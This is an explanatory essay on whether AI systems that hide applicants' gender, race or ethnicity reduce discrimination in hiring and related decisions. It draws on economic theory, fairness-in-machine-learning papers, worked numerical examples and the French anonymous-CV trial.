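# Does Masking Identity Through AI Mediators Reduce Discrimination?

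## What a masking mediator does and what counts as less discrimination

A masking mediator is an AI system that stands between a person and the human who judges them, and removes or disguises signs of the person's gender, race or ethnicity. It may take the names out of a job application, reword a text, change a voice during a call or conduct the interview itself. The hope is that a recruiter or prosecutor who cannot tell which group someone belongs to cannot discriminate on that basis.

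Organisations masked people's identities before AI mediators existed. Orchestras audition players behind screens, and employers in several European countries have tried anonymous job applications, using a form or a clerk to hide identifying details. Rinne (2014), in *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, reviewed those trials and judged that blacking out finished applications by hand was costly, slow and prone to error. Language models can do this work at low cost, even on long free text.

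Elif Kaya, an invented applicant, applies for an accounts job in Cologne. Her CV includes her name, a photograph, her date of birth, a year of maternity leave and Turkish as her mother tongue. The mediator removes the name, photograph and date of birth and passes on the rest under the heading "Candidate 114". The recruiter drawing up the shortlist sees only this document. When the recruiter decides to invite Candidate 114, somebody has to write to her by name. At the interview, the panel sees her face and hears her voice. Whoever settles the offer and the salary knows everything that was in the original CV.

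So the mask can prevent discrimination in shortlisting, but not in the interview or the offer. It also can't affect anything that happened before she applied, such as whether she heard about the vacancy.

### Kinds of mediator

The simplest kind of mediator uses redaction, which deletes identifying words or fields or replaces them with neutral placeholders. According to Rinne, anonymous applications typically leave out the photograph, the name and address, and any mention of sex, age, origin or family. Redaction can also be used on documents that weren't written to be anonymous. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a system that removes race-related details from police reports before California prosecutors read them.

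A rewriting mediator composes new text from the old, which can remove phrases that reveal identity but can also add new clues. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same German job profiles under male and female names and had them write CVs. The researchers then removed the names, neutralised the gendered job titles and trained a simple word-counting classifier to guess the gender of the name. For two of the models, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.90 and 0.92. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Much of the signal came from word choice. The models tended to use *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, in the women's CVs. Whether the name was German or Turkish left almost no trace. If a model sees the name before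 it writes, the name can influence the text in ways that remain after the name is removed.

Other mediators alter sound or pictures. *We built voice modulation to mask gender in technical interviews* (2016), from the interview-practice company interviewing.io, described a tool that made men sound like women and women like men during live interviews. According to the NZ Herald, the tool could also produce a gender-neutral voice, and it kept speakers' inflections so that they didn't sound robotic.

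The last kind of mediator takes over part of the judge's work. An AI interviewer asks the questions and gives the judge a transcript or summary, or a summarising model condenses a forty-page file to one page. The judge then sees what the model passes on, rather than the person's own words with gaps in them.

Whether a mediator only hides identity or also scores, ranks or recommends people matters more than the medium. A name can affect a score, so it can still influence a recruiter who sees only the score. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added different identity cues to 2,484 anonymised CVs, kept work history, education and skills identical, and asked five language models to estimate a salary for each version. The average estimate was higher for the male version in every combination of model and assigned recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The models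 included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are old, so the size of the gap may be different in current systems.

The gap in that experiment came from stereotyped descriptions as well as the name. The male versions had stereotypically male descriptions, such as "decisive" where the female version had "empathetic". Where Keita and colleagues could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An employer who redacts the header and then has a model score what remains has therefore dealt with only part of the problem.

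### How bias arises, and how it gets round a mask

Economists usually separate two motives for treating a group worse. Taste-based discrimination means treating people worse because one dislikes dealing with members of their group. An employer with this motive would reject Elif even with proof that she was the best accountant who applied. Statistical discrimination means judging a person by what one believes about the average member of their group. An employer might have nothing against Elif but assume that applicants with Turkish names write weaker German, and mark her down for it. That belief may be true or false of the average applicant with a Turkish name, and either way it may be wrong about her.

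The motives are hard to tell apart. Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026), in *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, pooled 2,928 estimates from experiments in hiring and rental housing around the world. They found that ethnic discrimination was about 15% stronger in hiring than in housing, while discrimination by social origin was about 43% stronger in housing. They suggest that taste matters more in hiring because coworkers have to spend their days together, while landlords use class to guess who will pay the rent. This explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it because they record only who got a reply.

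A perfect mask would block both motives at the step it covers, since each depends on the judge knowing or guessing the group. Real masks leave proxies, which are features that are not themselves gender, race or ethnicity but are correlated with them. Elif's redacted CV still has two, her maternity leave and her Turkish, and Rinne gives much the same pair as examples of what anonymous applications fail to hide. Proxies may not look like personal data. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found that languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity from anonymised Singaporean CVs, while hobbies and activities gave clues to gender. Deleting every proxy would also remove some qualifications, such as Elif's Turkish if the Cologne firm has Turkish-speaking clients.

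Leakage is whatever information about group identity remains after masking, through proxies or through wording like *Fachkraft*. It makes bias possible but does not prove that any occurs. Leininger and colleagues call it only a prerequisite for later bias, because a classifier built to find gender in a text may pick up cues that a recruiter would miss.

Even a mask with no leakage can fail through relocation, where discrimination disappears at the masked step and reappears at a later stage, through another cue or against another group. If the panel that interviews Elif dislikes her background, she may travel to the interview only to be rejected because of it. Rinne points out that anonymous applications assume prejudice matters more when people judge a paper application than when they meet the applicant, and thought that discrimination was strongest at the invitation stage. But more recently,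 Lippens, Neyt and Baert (2025) report in *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* that ethnic discrimination appears to almost triple by the interview stage, and that discrimination after the first callback correlates only weakly with discrimination at the CV stage. If so, an employer cannot infer from a fair shortlist that the offers will be fair.

### Three aims that a mask can pull apart

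"Less discrimination" may mean any of three things. One is equal treatment of identical candidates, so that changing only the name on a CV doesn't change the decision. Another is equal outcomes, meaning that groups are selected at similar rates. A common measure of this is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The third is accuracy, meaning that the people selected are those who will do the job well.

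These are often similar, but not always. Suppose that 200 people apply for the Cologne job, 100 from the majority and 100 from a minority, and that the recruiter shortlists 20. The only useful information on the CVs is whether an applicant has done a relevant internship, which 30 majority applicants and 10 minority applicants have. Many of the majority applicants got theirs through family contacts, while the minority applicants had to compete openly for theirs. As a result, 50% of the majority interns would do the job well, compared with 80% of the minority interns. The recruiter shortlists only people with the internship.

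| How the recruiter chooses | Shortlisted, majority / minority | Chance for someone with the internship, majority / minority | Selection-rate ratio | Good workers expected among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees names, prefers the majority | 18 / 2 | 60% / 20% | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| Cannot see names, picks among interns at random | 15 / 5 | 50% / 50% | 0.33 | 11.5 |
| Sees names, gives each group half the places | 10 / 10 | 33% / 100% | 1.00 | 13.0 |

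When the mask is applied to the recruiter who prefers the majority, equality of treatment, the minority's share of places and the quality of the shortlist all improve. When it is applied to the recruiter who splits the places evenly, treatment becomes equal, but the minority's share falls by half and the shortlist gets worse. The numbers in this example were chosen to favour the second recruiter. If the internship had been a weaker signal for minority applicants than for majority ones, the even split would have made the shortlist less accurate, and masking would have restored some of that accuracy.

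The example illustrates that the effect of a mask depends on what the judge was doing before. Rinne draws the same conclusion from the European trials and advises employers to find out first whether they are starting from discrimination, affirmative action or equal opportunity.

The masked shortlist is still lopsided, at 15 to 5, because of the internships, although nobody treated anyone unequally in drawing it up. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas separate the direct effect of group identity on a decision from disparities caused by discriminatory decisions elsewhere, such as those that give people unequal chances to build skills. A mask acts on the direct effect. It leaves the inherited disparities in place, and may entrench them if it stops a judge from allowing for them.

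Equal treatment can also make hiring less accurate. An employer whose beliefs about group averages are correct may choose slightly better workers by using them, and masking would remove that advantage. American law does not accept this as an excuse. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) cites federal guidance that bars employers from basing hiring decisions on stereotypes and assumptions about race or sex, whatever the motive.

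### Measuring discrimination with matched applications

Researchers must show that discrimination exists before they can test whether a mask removes it. Comparing the careers of workers who look similar on paper is not enough, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. The standard solution is a correspondence experiment, in which researchers send fictitious CVs to real vacancies and count the replies. The same CV sometimes carries a name typical of one group and sometimes a name typical of another. Because the names are assigned at random, a difference in replies comes from the name.

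The best-known study of this kind is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). It is often treated as the origin of the method, although Bertrand and Mullainathan say they were building on British tests dating back to 1970. They sent close to 5,000 CVs in answer to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with distinctively African-American names. In their data, a White name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight extra years of experience.

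The gap in callback rates was wider among stronger CVs. A stronger CV raised the rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American names. Masking would therefore have helped Black applicants with stronger CVs the most, since their extra qualifications brought them almost no additional callbacks.

How much a mask would help Black applicants depends on what employers do when they cannot see names. They might call everyone at the old rate for White applicants. But if the number of interview places is fixed, both groups would be called at the same rate, about 8% in an evenly split pool like this one, and the rate for White applicants would fall as the rate for Black applicants rose.

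Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge several weak points in their study. They could count callbacks but not job offers or wages. Some employers may not have noticed the names or inferred race from them, and newspaper advertisements exclude jobs that people find through friends. The method also mainly tests equal treatment. It holds qualifications fixed, so it provides little evidence about unequal outcomes that arise from differences in qualifications, and none about who would have done the job well.

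Within those limits, the findings on ethnicity are consistent. Lippens and colleagues pooled recent experiments from many countries and estimated that ethnic minority applicants receive 29% fewer positive replies on average, and that applicants of Middle Eastern or North African descent receive 41% fewer.

*Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 American studies with 243,202 applications and found no significant gender discrimination overall, but the direction varied with the job and with race. In occupations where most workers are women, White women got more callbacks than White men, but Black women had no such advantage over Black men.

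Discrimination also varies widely between employers, which an average does not show. Kline and colleagues sent roughly 84,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They sampled up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, to distinguish a company's habits from one manager's. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a much smaller proportional gap than in 2004. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, allowing for about one false accusation among them.

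*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), a follow-up that named 97 of the companies, estimated an average racial gap in contact rates of 24% at the firms with the worst grade and 3% at those with the best. Because a mask can remove only existing bias, it could change who gets a call at a firm with the worst grade but would make little difference at one with the best, however well it worked. The firms with the worst grades may not be the ones that buy it.

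Masking gender might disadvantage the group that the mask's buyer meant to help. Kline and colleagues found that men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Clothing retailers tended to favour women, so hiding gender on applications to them would, if it changed anything, bring more men in for interview.

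## When hiding identity should help, do nothing or do harm

The effect of hiding identity depends on how the judge treated applicants when identity was visible and how well the judge can still guess an applicant's group.

Most of the reasoning needs only a simple model in which a judge reads each applicant's file and gives it a score out of 100. If the judge knows the applicant's group, they may then raise or lower the score. The applicants with the highest scores get interviews.

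### A biased judge and a file without clues

Suppose a recruiter takes 10 points off every applicant with a Turkish name, and nothing else in the file hints at anyone's background. Once the mediator hides the names, the recruiter can't apply the penalty. Elif Kaya's score rises by 10 points, the scores of applicants without Turkish names stay the same, and the gap closes. Masking works whether the penalty comes from dislike or from beliefs about group averages, and *Ban The Box?* (2022), a theoretical paper about hiring, extends the point to implicit bias.

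Even a perfect mask guarantees only equal treatment, though. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, describes a lender who has no prejudice and never sees which group a borrower belongs to, yet turns away good borrowers from one group more often than from the other. The lender has only financial data, which predict repayment imperfectly. A borrower whose true ability to repay is *a* can expect a score of

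(1 − γ) × μ + γ × *a*

where μ is the average ability in the borrower's group and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in ability that the data capture. Say that one group averages 60 and the other 40, and that γ is 0.5. A borrower with an ability of 70 can then expect a score of 65 in the group that averages 60, but only 55 in the group that averages 40. The difference comes from the financial data. Able people in the poorer group tend to have smaller savings and lower incomes than equally able people in the richer one, so they look like worse risks.

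Reich found the same pattern in American survey data. A model that used only assets, debt and income was less likely to class people as creditworthy if they had no education beyond high school, even among those who went on to pay their rent and bills.

A mediator that masks too much can widen the gap between equally able people, because removing useful detail lowers γ. In the example, the gap is 10 points when γ is 0.5 and 4 points when γ is 0.8. Reich instead recommends collecting more data about applicants from the disadvantaged group.

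### A judge who was already helping

If the recruiter had been adding 10 points to the scores of applicants with Turkish names, the mask would take those points away.

An algorithm without a diversity target can also be a judge of this kind. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) tested a hiring algorithm that scored applicants on their predicted quality and added a bonus for types of applicant it had little data on, so that the firm would learn more about them. When the algorithm could use race, ethnicity and gender, 24% of the applicants it selected were Black or Hispanic. Without that information the share was 14%, compared with 10% under human recruiters. Blinding therefore removed most of the algorithm's advantage over the recruiters on this measure. It also ended a disadvantage for Asian applicants, who had received smaller bonuses because the sample contained so many of them.

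Losing such help counts as harm if the extra points made up for obstacles that the file doesn't show, but not if they were simply a preference. The same is true of the even split of places in the Cologne example.

### Allowing for a person's background

Contextual adjustment means reading a weak signal more leniently because the judge knows the person's background. Elif's CV includes a year of maternity leave, which the mediator in Cologne passed on. A stricter mediator would delete it because it reveals her sex, but her job dates would still show an unexplained one-year gap. The recruiter might have disregarded the gap if they had known about the leave, but without that knowledge they may wonder whether she lost her job. Deleting the leave removes a possible reason for bias but also a reason for leniency, which may have been worth more to her.

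The same problem arises with COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) compares the scores with actual reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. The paper reports anecdotal evidence that some judges discount women's scores. If a mediator hid the defendant's gender but passed on the score, judges could not apply that discount, and women would look more dangerous than they are.

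Context can also change how much weight a signal deserves. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) shows that identity can matter to an employer even when two groups are equally skilled on average, because the traits employers can see may track skill more closely in one group than in the other. Suppose both groups average 50, and a school exam measures skill well in group A but poorly in group B. To estimate someone's skill, a careful judge would move 80% of the way from the average to the exam result for a person in group A, but only 40% of the way for a person in group B. If the mask hides the group, and the people with each result are split evenly between the groups, the judge's best estimate is 60% of the way for everyone.

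| Exam result | Estimate for group A, group visible | Estimate for group B, group visible | Estimate for anyone, group hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 42 | 38 |
| 70 | 66 | 58 | 62 |

Masking lowers the interview chances of group B's weak candidates by four points and raises those of its strong candidates by four. So a mask may leave a minority's average chances almost unchanged while shifting interviews from some of its members to others.

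*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a French trial in which anonymous CVs made firms less likely to interview minority candidates. One explanation it offers is that firms could no longer be lenient towards these candidates when their identity was hidden.

In both contextual adjustment and statistical discrimination, the judge uses group membership to interpret an ambiguous file. A mask therefore can't block the harmful inference without also blocking the helpful one. A rewriting mediator might do a little better by passing on the context without the identity, such as by changing "maternity leave" to "approved leave". But if women take more approved leave than men, the new wording is still a clue to gender.

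### A judge who can guess

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a decision is fair as long as nobody gives the decision-maker the protected attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) illustrates it with CVs that leave out gender and ethnicity, and objects that proxies can still convey them. A basic identity in probability shows how much difference blinding makes:

E[Y | X] = Σ_g P(g | X) × E[Y | X, g]

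Y is the outcome the judge or model predicts, X is the masked file and g is a group. The left-hand side is the best prediction from the masked file alone. On the right, E[Y | X, g] is the best prediction for a person in group g with that file, and P(g | X) is the chance that a person with that file belongs to g. The blind prediction is therefore an average of the predictions that use the group, weighted by how likely each group is given the file. If the file reveals the group, that group's chance is 1 and the others are 0, so the blind prediction equals the one that uses the group.

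The two predictions are also the same when knowing the person's group adds nothing to what the file already shows. Blinding changes the prediction only when the group matters and the file doesn't fully reveal which group the person belongs to.

A model can discriminate against a group without being told to look for it. If it learns to predict the ratings that biased recruiters gave past applicants, it will mark people down for anything in the file that went with low ratings, including hobbies and postcodes. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious indicators of identity from applications changed language models' selection-rate ratios relatively little.

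The best-known objection to blindness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They considered an advertising network that used people's browsing histories to help a bank decide which credit cards to show them, and argued that months or years of online activity may contain "redundant encodings" of a trait, meaning other details that together reveal it. Deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost certainly doesn't hide that a man is gay, because the sexual preferences of his male friends are a good indication of his own. Such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists, and people who do know about it can use it on purpose. In redlining, for instance, American lenders refused business in particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of colour.

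Dwork and colleagues proposed to require instead that similar people receive similar treatment. Somebody first defines a distance between every two applicants, which is small if they are alike for the task at hand. The rule is then

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d(x, y) is the distance between applicants x and y, M(x) gives the chances of each outcome for x, and D measures how far apart two sets of chances are. Two applicants at distance zero must have identical chances.

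The distance measure may have to take group membership into account. Dwork and colleagues describe a view behind some affirmative action, that unequal access to resources leaves people's potential undeveloped. On this view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group are similar to the strongest members of the rest of the population even if their records look different. Such a measure writes contextual adjustment into the rule, and a judge who couldn't see group membership couldn't apply it. The proposal's weak point is finding a measure that people will accept, which Dwork and colleagues count among its most challenging aspects. An employer who already had an agreed measure of how similar two applicants are would have little need to hide their identities.

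### How much of the bias survives a guess

In practice, a file usually gives some clue to the applicant's group without making it certain. Suppose 70% of applicants are in group A and 30% are in group B. A club that has nothing to do with the job appears on the CVs of 10% of group A and 80% of group B. The judge takes 10 points off anyone in group B.

Out of 1,000 applicants, 310 belong to the club, and 240 of them are in group B. A judge who can't see the group but knows these proportions can use Bayes' rule to work out that a club member has a 77% chance of being in group B (240 out of 310), and a non-member has a 9% chance (60 out of 690). If the judge deducts points in proportion to that chance, members lose 7.7 points and non-members lose 0.9. The last column of the table shows a cruder judge, who treats all club members as group B and everyone else as group A.

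| | Applicants | Points lost, group visible | Points lost, group hidden, Bayes' rule | Points lost, group hidden, crude guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, club member | 240 | 10 | 7.7 | 10 |
| Group B, non-member | 60 | 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Group A, club member | 70 | 0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| Group A, non-member | 630 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average in group B | 300 | 10 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Average in group A | 700 | 0 | 1.6 | 1 |
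| Gap between the groups | | 10 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Total for all applicants | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,100 |

When the judge uses Bayes' rule, the mask cuts the gap from 10 points to about 4.8. The total penalty is still 3,000 points, but group A now takes 1,090 of them. Its 70 club members account for about half of that share, although they are a tenth of the group. In group B, people who never joined the club gain the most, while members get back little more than two points each.

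Even though club membership predicts an applicant's group with an AUC of 0.85, the mask removes about half of the gap. The AUC alone doesn't determine how much of the gap survives. If group B made up only 10% of applicants, the AUC would still be 0.85, but only 31% of the gap would survive, because slightly more than half of the club's members would then belong to group A.

The example assumes that the judge knows the proportions and deducts points exactly in line with the probability. It also assumes that the 10 points reflect no real difference in ability, and that applicants don't respond by leaving the club off their CVs. Real judges may behave differently. A judge who never thinks about what the club implies deducts nothing, so the gap disappears, while the crude guesser leaves a gap of 7 points.

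The effect of a deduction also depends on how close the applicant is to the cut-off. Suppose applicants would clear it by 5 points without a deduction. When their group is visible, the judge accepts all of those in group A and rejects all of those in group B. When it is hidden and the judge uses Bayes' rule, the judge rejects club members and accepts everyone else, which means accepting 90% of group A and 20% of group B. Applicants who would clear the cut-off by 8 points are all accepted when their group is hidden, because the largest deduction is then 7.7 points. In this example, masking fully protects strong applicants but leaves a large gap between the groups among applicants near the cut-off.

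Leakage lets judges help a group as well as discriminate against it. A judge who wanted to add 10 points for group B would still add 7.7 for club members, and a judge who adjusts for context could still make part of that adjustment.

The mediator could also hide the club, and according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), policymakers may expect developers to find and eliminate strong proxies. But it is hard to know where to stop. Walia and colleagues borrow a description of race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of signals including names, language, location and appearance. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that nearly every commonly used variable correlates to some degree with group membership. Hiding the club does no harm only because the club is irrelevant to the job in this example. Hiding a qualification, such as a degree or Elif's Turkish, would lower γ in Reich's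 formula.

### Should a predictor see race?

Some economists go further and argue that hiding race from an algorithm can hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) separates estimating how each person would do from deciding whom to select. Someone who wants a fairer result has reason to change the decision, for example by setting a different threshold for each group, but no reason to want a less accurate estimate. In the paper's empirical example from college admissions, including variables such as race increased both equity and efficiency.

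Both can rise together because a college that wants to admit 100 minority students will also want the 100 most likely to do well. If the same grades predict success differently in different groups, an estimate that ignores the group will rank those applicants less accurately, and the college will admit some of the wrong ones.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* how leaving race out of a medical model can harm patients. They used American survey data on 18,000 people and assumed that screening for diabetes is worthwhile if a patient's risk is above 1.5%. A model that used age and body mass index but not race estimated the risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with an index of 21.5 at about 1.15%, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that estimate was close to 2%. For a 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5, the estimate was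 1.9% and the actual rate was 1.3%. The model without race would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and would screen about 9% of White patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

The problem also arises outside diabetes. In the later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that rules limiting the effect of race or gender typically produce strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal.

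The case for blindness is partly legal. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that American courts are especially strict in reviewing government decisions explicitly based on race. When they wrote in 2018, some race-conscious college admissions were a permitted exception. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a college that set different thresholds by race today would have a very weak legal defence.

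An employer that is blind to race can also break discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule didn't mention race, but it excluded most Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. The Supreme Court held that the rule was illegal whatever the company's motive.

There are also moral reasons for blindness. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to keep race out of medical diagnosis, such as guarding against biological determinism, even though patients in every group then get worse care. People can reasonably object to being turned down for a job because of how others in their group performed, even if the statistics about the group are correct. Blindness is also easier to check than good intentions, because an employer can show that a recruiter never received a name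 but would struggle to show how a recruiter used one.

The argument against blinding applies less to a masking mediator when nobody can trust or inspect the judge. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) considers private firms that control the algorithm, some of which want to discriminate. It reports that a regulator does best to let firms use any characteristic that predicts the outcome, provided that they must disclose their full training data and procedure. A human recruiter can't disclose anything comparable, so the argument is strongest for a model that outsiders can audit and much weaker for a human judge from whom a mediator hides identity.

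The argument also holds only if the model predicts an outcome that measures what matters. Rambachan and colleagues cite a widely used American health algorithm that was supposed to direct the sickest patients to extra care. It predicted medical costs, a poor measure of health, and large racial disparities followed. Hiring models have a similar problem because the outcome they predict is often a manager's rating. If the managers were biased, a model that sees race can reproduce all of their bias, while one that doesn't can reproduce only the part it picks up through proxies for race.

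### What trials should find

A trial in which masking changes nothing is hard to interpret, because the judges may have had no bias or may have guessed the group from the remaining information. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by showing the names to some of the judges. If those judges treat both groups alike, there was no bias for masking to remove.

If masking lowers a minority's share of interviews, researchers should look at which of its members lost out, because the pattern can suggest the cause. If judges had been favoring the whole group, minority applicants of every kind should lose. If they had been making allowances for a specific obstacle, the losses should fall on people whose files show its effects, such as a career gap or a weak school. If they had been giving less weight to the group's grades, its weakest applicants should lose and its strongest should gain.

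If the employers that discriminate most are also the least likely to choose to hide applicants' identities, voluntary schemes should help minority applicants less than compulsory schemes do, and should even harm them where participating employers already favour minority applicants.

If judges use a proxy to guess the identity that masking hides, masking should hurt majority applicants who have the proxy and most help minority applicants who don't. Bans on asking about criminal records test the same idea with race as the proxy, since the law hides the record and an employer may use race to guess it.

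How much discrimination moves to the interview after masking should depend on why the judge discriminates. If the judge dislikes the applicants' group, the gap should return at the interview. But a good interview could correct a mistaken belief about the applicants' work, so more of the gain from masking should last until the offer.

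## Randomised trials of anonymised job applications

The first large randomised trial of anonymous job applications took place in France. After the 2005 riots in the suburbs of Paris and other cities, parliament passed an act requiring firms with more than fifty employees to recruit from anonymous CVs. According to J-PAL's case study *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, the government never issued the regulations needed to bring the act into force. In 2009, the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, instead began offering anonymous CVs to firms that agreed to take them, and three economists used this scheme to find out what effect the law would have had.

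### An employment office as mediator

In the trial described in *Evaluation de l’impact du CV anonyme* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2011), employers with a vacancy lasting more than three months asked Pôle Emploi to preselect candidates. An adviser put together a first batch of suitable CVs. A computer then randomly decided whether the employer would get them with or without names, so the adviser couldn't choose different people for the anonymous vacancies. Pôle Emploi sent every CV for a given vacancy in the same form.

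In the French trial, the employer then chose whom to interview. If the CVs were anonymous, the adviser acted as mediator and arranged the appointments, so the employer learned who the candidates were only when they met. In the Cologne example, by contrast, somebody at the firm has to write to Candidate 114 by name.

Pôle Emploi removed the block of personal details at the top of the CV, including the name, address and date of birth. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* also lists gender, nationality, photograph, marital status and number of children among the details removed. The rest of the CV was unchanged. A woman might still reveal her sex by using the feminine form of a job title, and the date of a diploma indicated someone's approximate age. Languages and past workplaces could hint at a candidate's origin or neighbourhood.

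At first the redaction was automatic, but it worked only on CVs that candidates had entered in Pôle Emploi's online form. Many candidates found the form difficult, advisers had to help them, and employers waited longer for their first CVs. Only about five vacancies a week entered the trial. From February 2010, advisers could send ordinary Word or PDF files to head office, where staff removed the identifying details. About four in five vacancies were handled this way.

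The trial enrolled 1,005 vacancies, one from each firm or branch. Employers dropped out in 254 cases before random assignment, leaving 385 vacancies with named CVs and 366 with anonymous ones. The main analysis covers 1,260 candidates for 598 of these vacancies. The researchers surveyed candidates to learn who got an interview, and fewer than 70% of those they approached replied. Reply rates did not differ significantly between the two arms.

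### Minority candidates lost interviews

Behaghel and colleagues compared two groups of candidates of about equal size. The first, called minority candidates here, consisted of immigrants, children of immigrant fathers and residents of deprived neighbourhoods that the state had singled out for support. The second was everyone else.

| | Minority candidates | Other candidates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
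| Interviewed, named CVs | 9.5% | 11.9% | 2.4 points |
| Interviewed, anonymous CVs | 4.6% | 17.8% | 13.2 points |
| Hired, named CVs | 2.1% | 2.2% | about 0 |
| Hired, anonymous CVs | 1.7% | 5.2% | 3.5 points |

Anonymity cut minority candidates' chance of an interview by about half and widened the gap in interview rates between them and other candidates by 10.9 percentage points (the 95% confidence interval excludes zero). Employers held about as many interviews with or without anonymity, so other candidates gained roughly the number of interviews that minority candidates lost.

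The evidence on hiring is weaker. The gap in hiring rates between minority and other candidates widened by 3.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a widening of 7.6 points to a narrowing of 0.7. Almost all of the change came from a rise in the other candidates' hiring rate. The rate for minority candidates fell by just 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 1.5. J-PAL's summaries report that anonymity made firms less likely to hire minority candidates, but the 2011 figures support only the claim that these candidates fell behind the others. Perhaps most of the interviews they lost would not have led to a job.

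There are two further reasons for caution. First, the researchers did not fix the comparison group in advance. They started with sixteen groups based on sex, age, neighbourhood and origin, and looked for the characteristics that changed the effect of anonymity. This kind of search tends to pick out effects that chance has exaggerated. Second, the strength of the result varied when they reran the analysis in other ways, for example by using first names to measure origin and by adding candidates whom advisers had selected after the draw. Anonymity hurt minority candidates in every version, but the effect was smaller in some and not always statistically significant.

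The trial gives fairly good evidence that anonymity reduced minority candidates' chances of getting an interview at these firms, but rather poor evidence of how large the reduction was.

Anonymising CVs placed little burden on employers. They filled as many posts, in about the same time, and kept similar proportions of new recruits after the probation period. Pôle Emploi bore the cost of redacting the CVs and arranging the interviews. The retention result relates to accuracy, the third of the aims that masking can affect differently. Hiding names did not noticeably improve or worsen the match between worker and job. However, this is a crude test, because only about a third of the completed recruitments involved hiring anyone who had come through Pôle Emploi, and employers could also consider named CVs from other sources for the same vacancy.

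### Men recruiting women, and women recruiting men

On average, anonymity had no clear effect on women's chance of an interview, which rose by 3.5 percentage points relative to men's (95% interval −5.6 to +12.6). But the effects were opposite for male and female recruiters. The table shows the results for male recruiters.

| Male recruiter | Women's chance | Men's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, named CVs | 1 in 27 | 1 in 5 |
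| Interview, anonymous CVs | 1 in 6 | 1 in 13 |
| Hired, named CVs | 1 in 167 | 1 in 34 |
| Hired, anonymous CVs | 1 in 17 | 1 in 59 |

The pattern reversed with female recruiters. Women were 5.2 percentage points more likely than men to get an interview when the CVs had names, and anonymity lowered their chances relative to men's by 18.1 points. Similarly, recruiters under 45 were less likely to interview candidates over 50 when CVs were not anonymised, and anonymity closed the gap.

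Behaghel and colleagues conclude that recruiters favour people like themselves and that anonymity stops them. Anonymity therefore helps women when men recruit and men when women recruit, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Hiscox (2016), in *Unconscious Bias in Hiring in the Australian Public Service*, reports that anonymity seemed to improve women's chances of an interview in a 2012 version of the French study. In the 2011 figures, that improvement is clear only where the recruiter was a man.

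The size of these effects is hard to believe. Removing favouritism should leave men and women with the chances their CVs earn. Instead, women went from far behind men to well ahead of them when the recruiter was a man, and men moved ahead of women when the recruiter was a woman. For both reversals to be genuine, women would need to have had stronger CVs than men where a man was recruiting and weaker ones where a woman was. This is possible, because men and women may recruit for different kinds of job. But the analysis depends on a survey that only 57% of recruiters answered, and small samples often exaggerate effects, so the direction is more certain than the size. The researchers got similar results from a larger sample, using Pôle Emploi's own records of its contacts at each firm.

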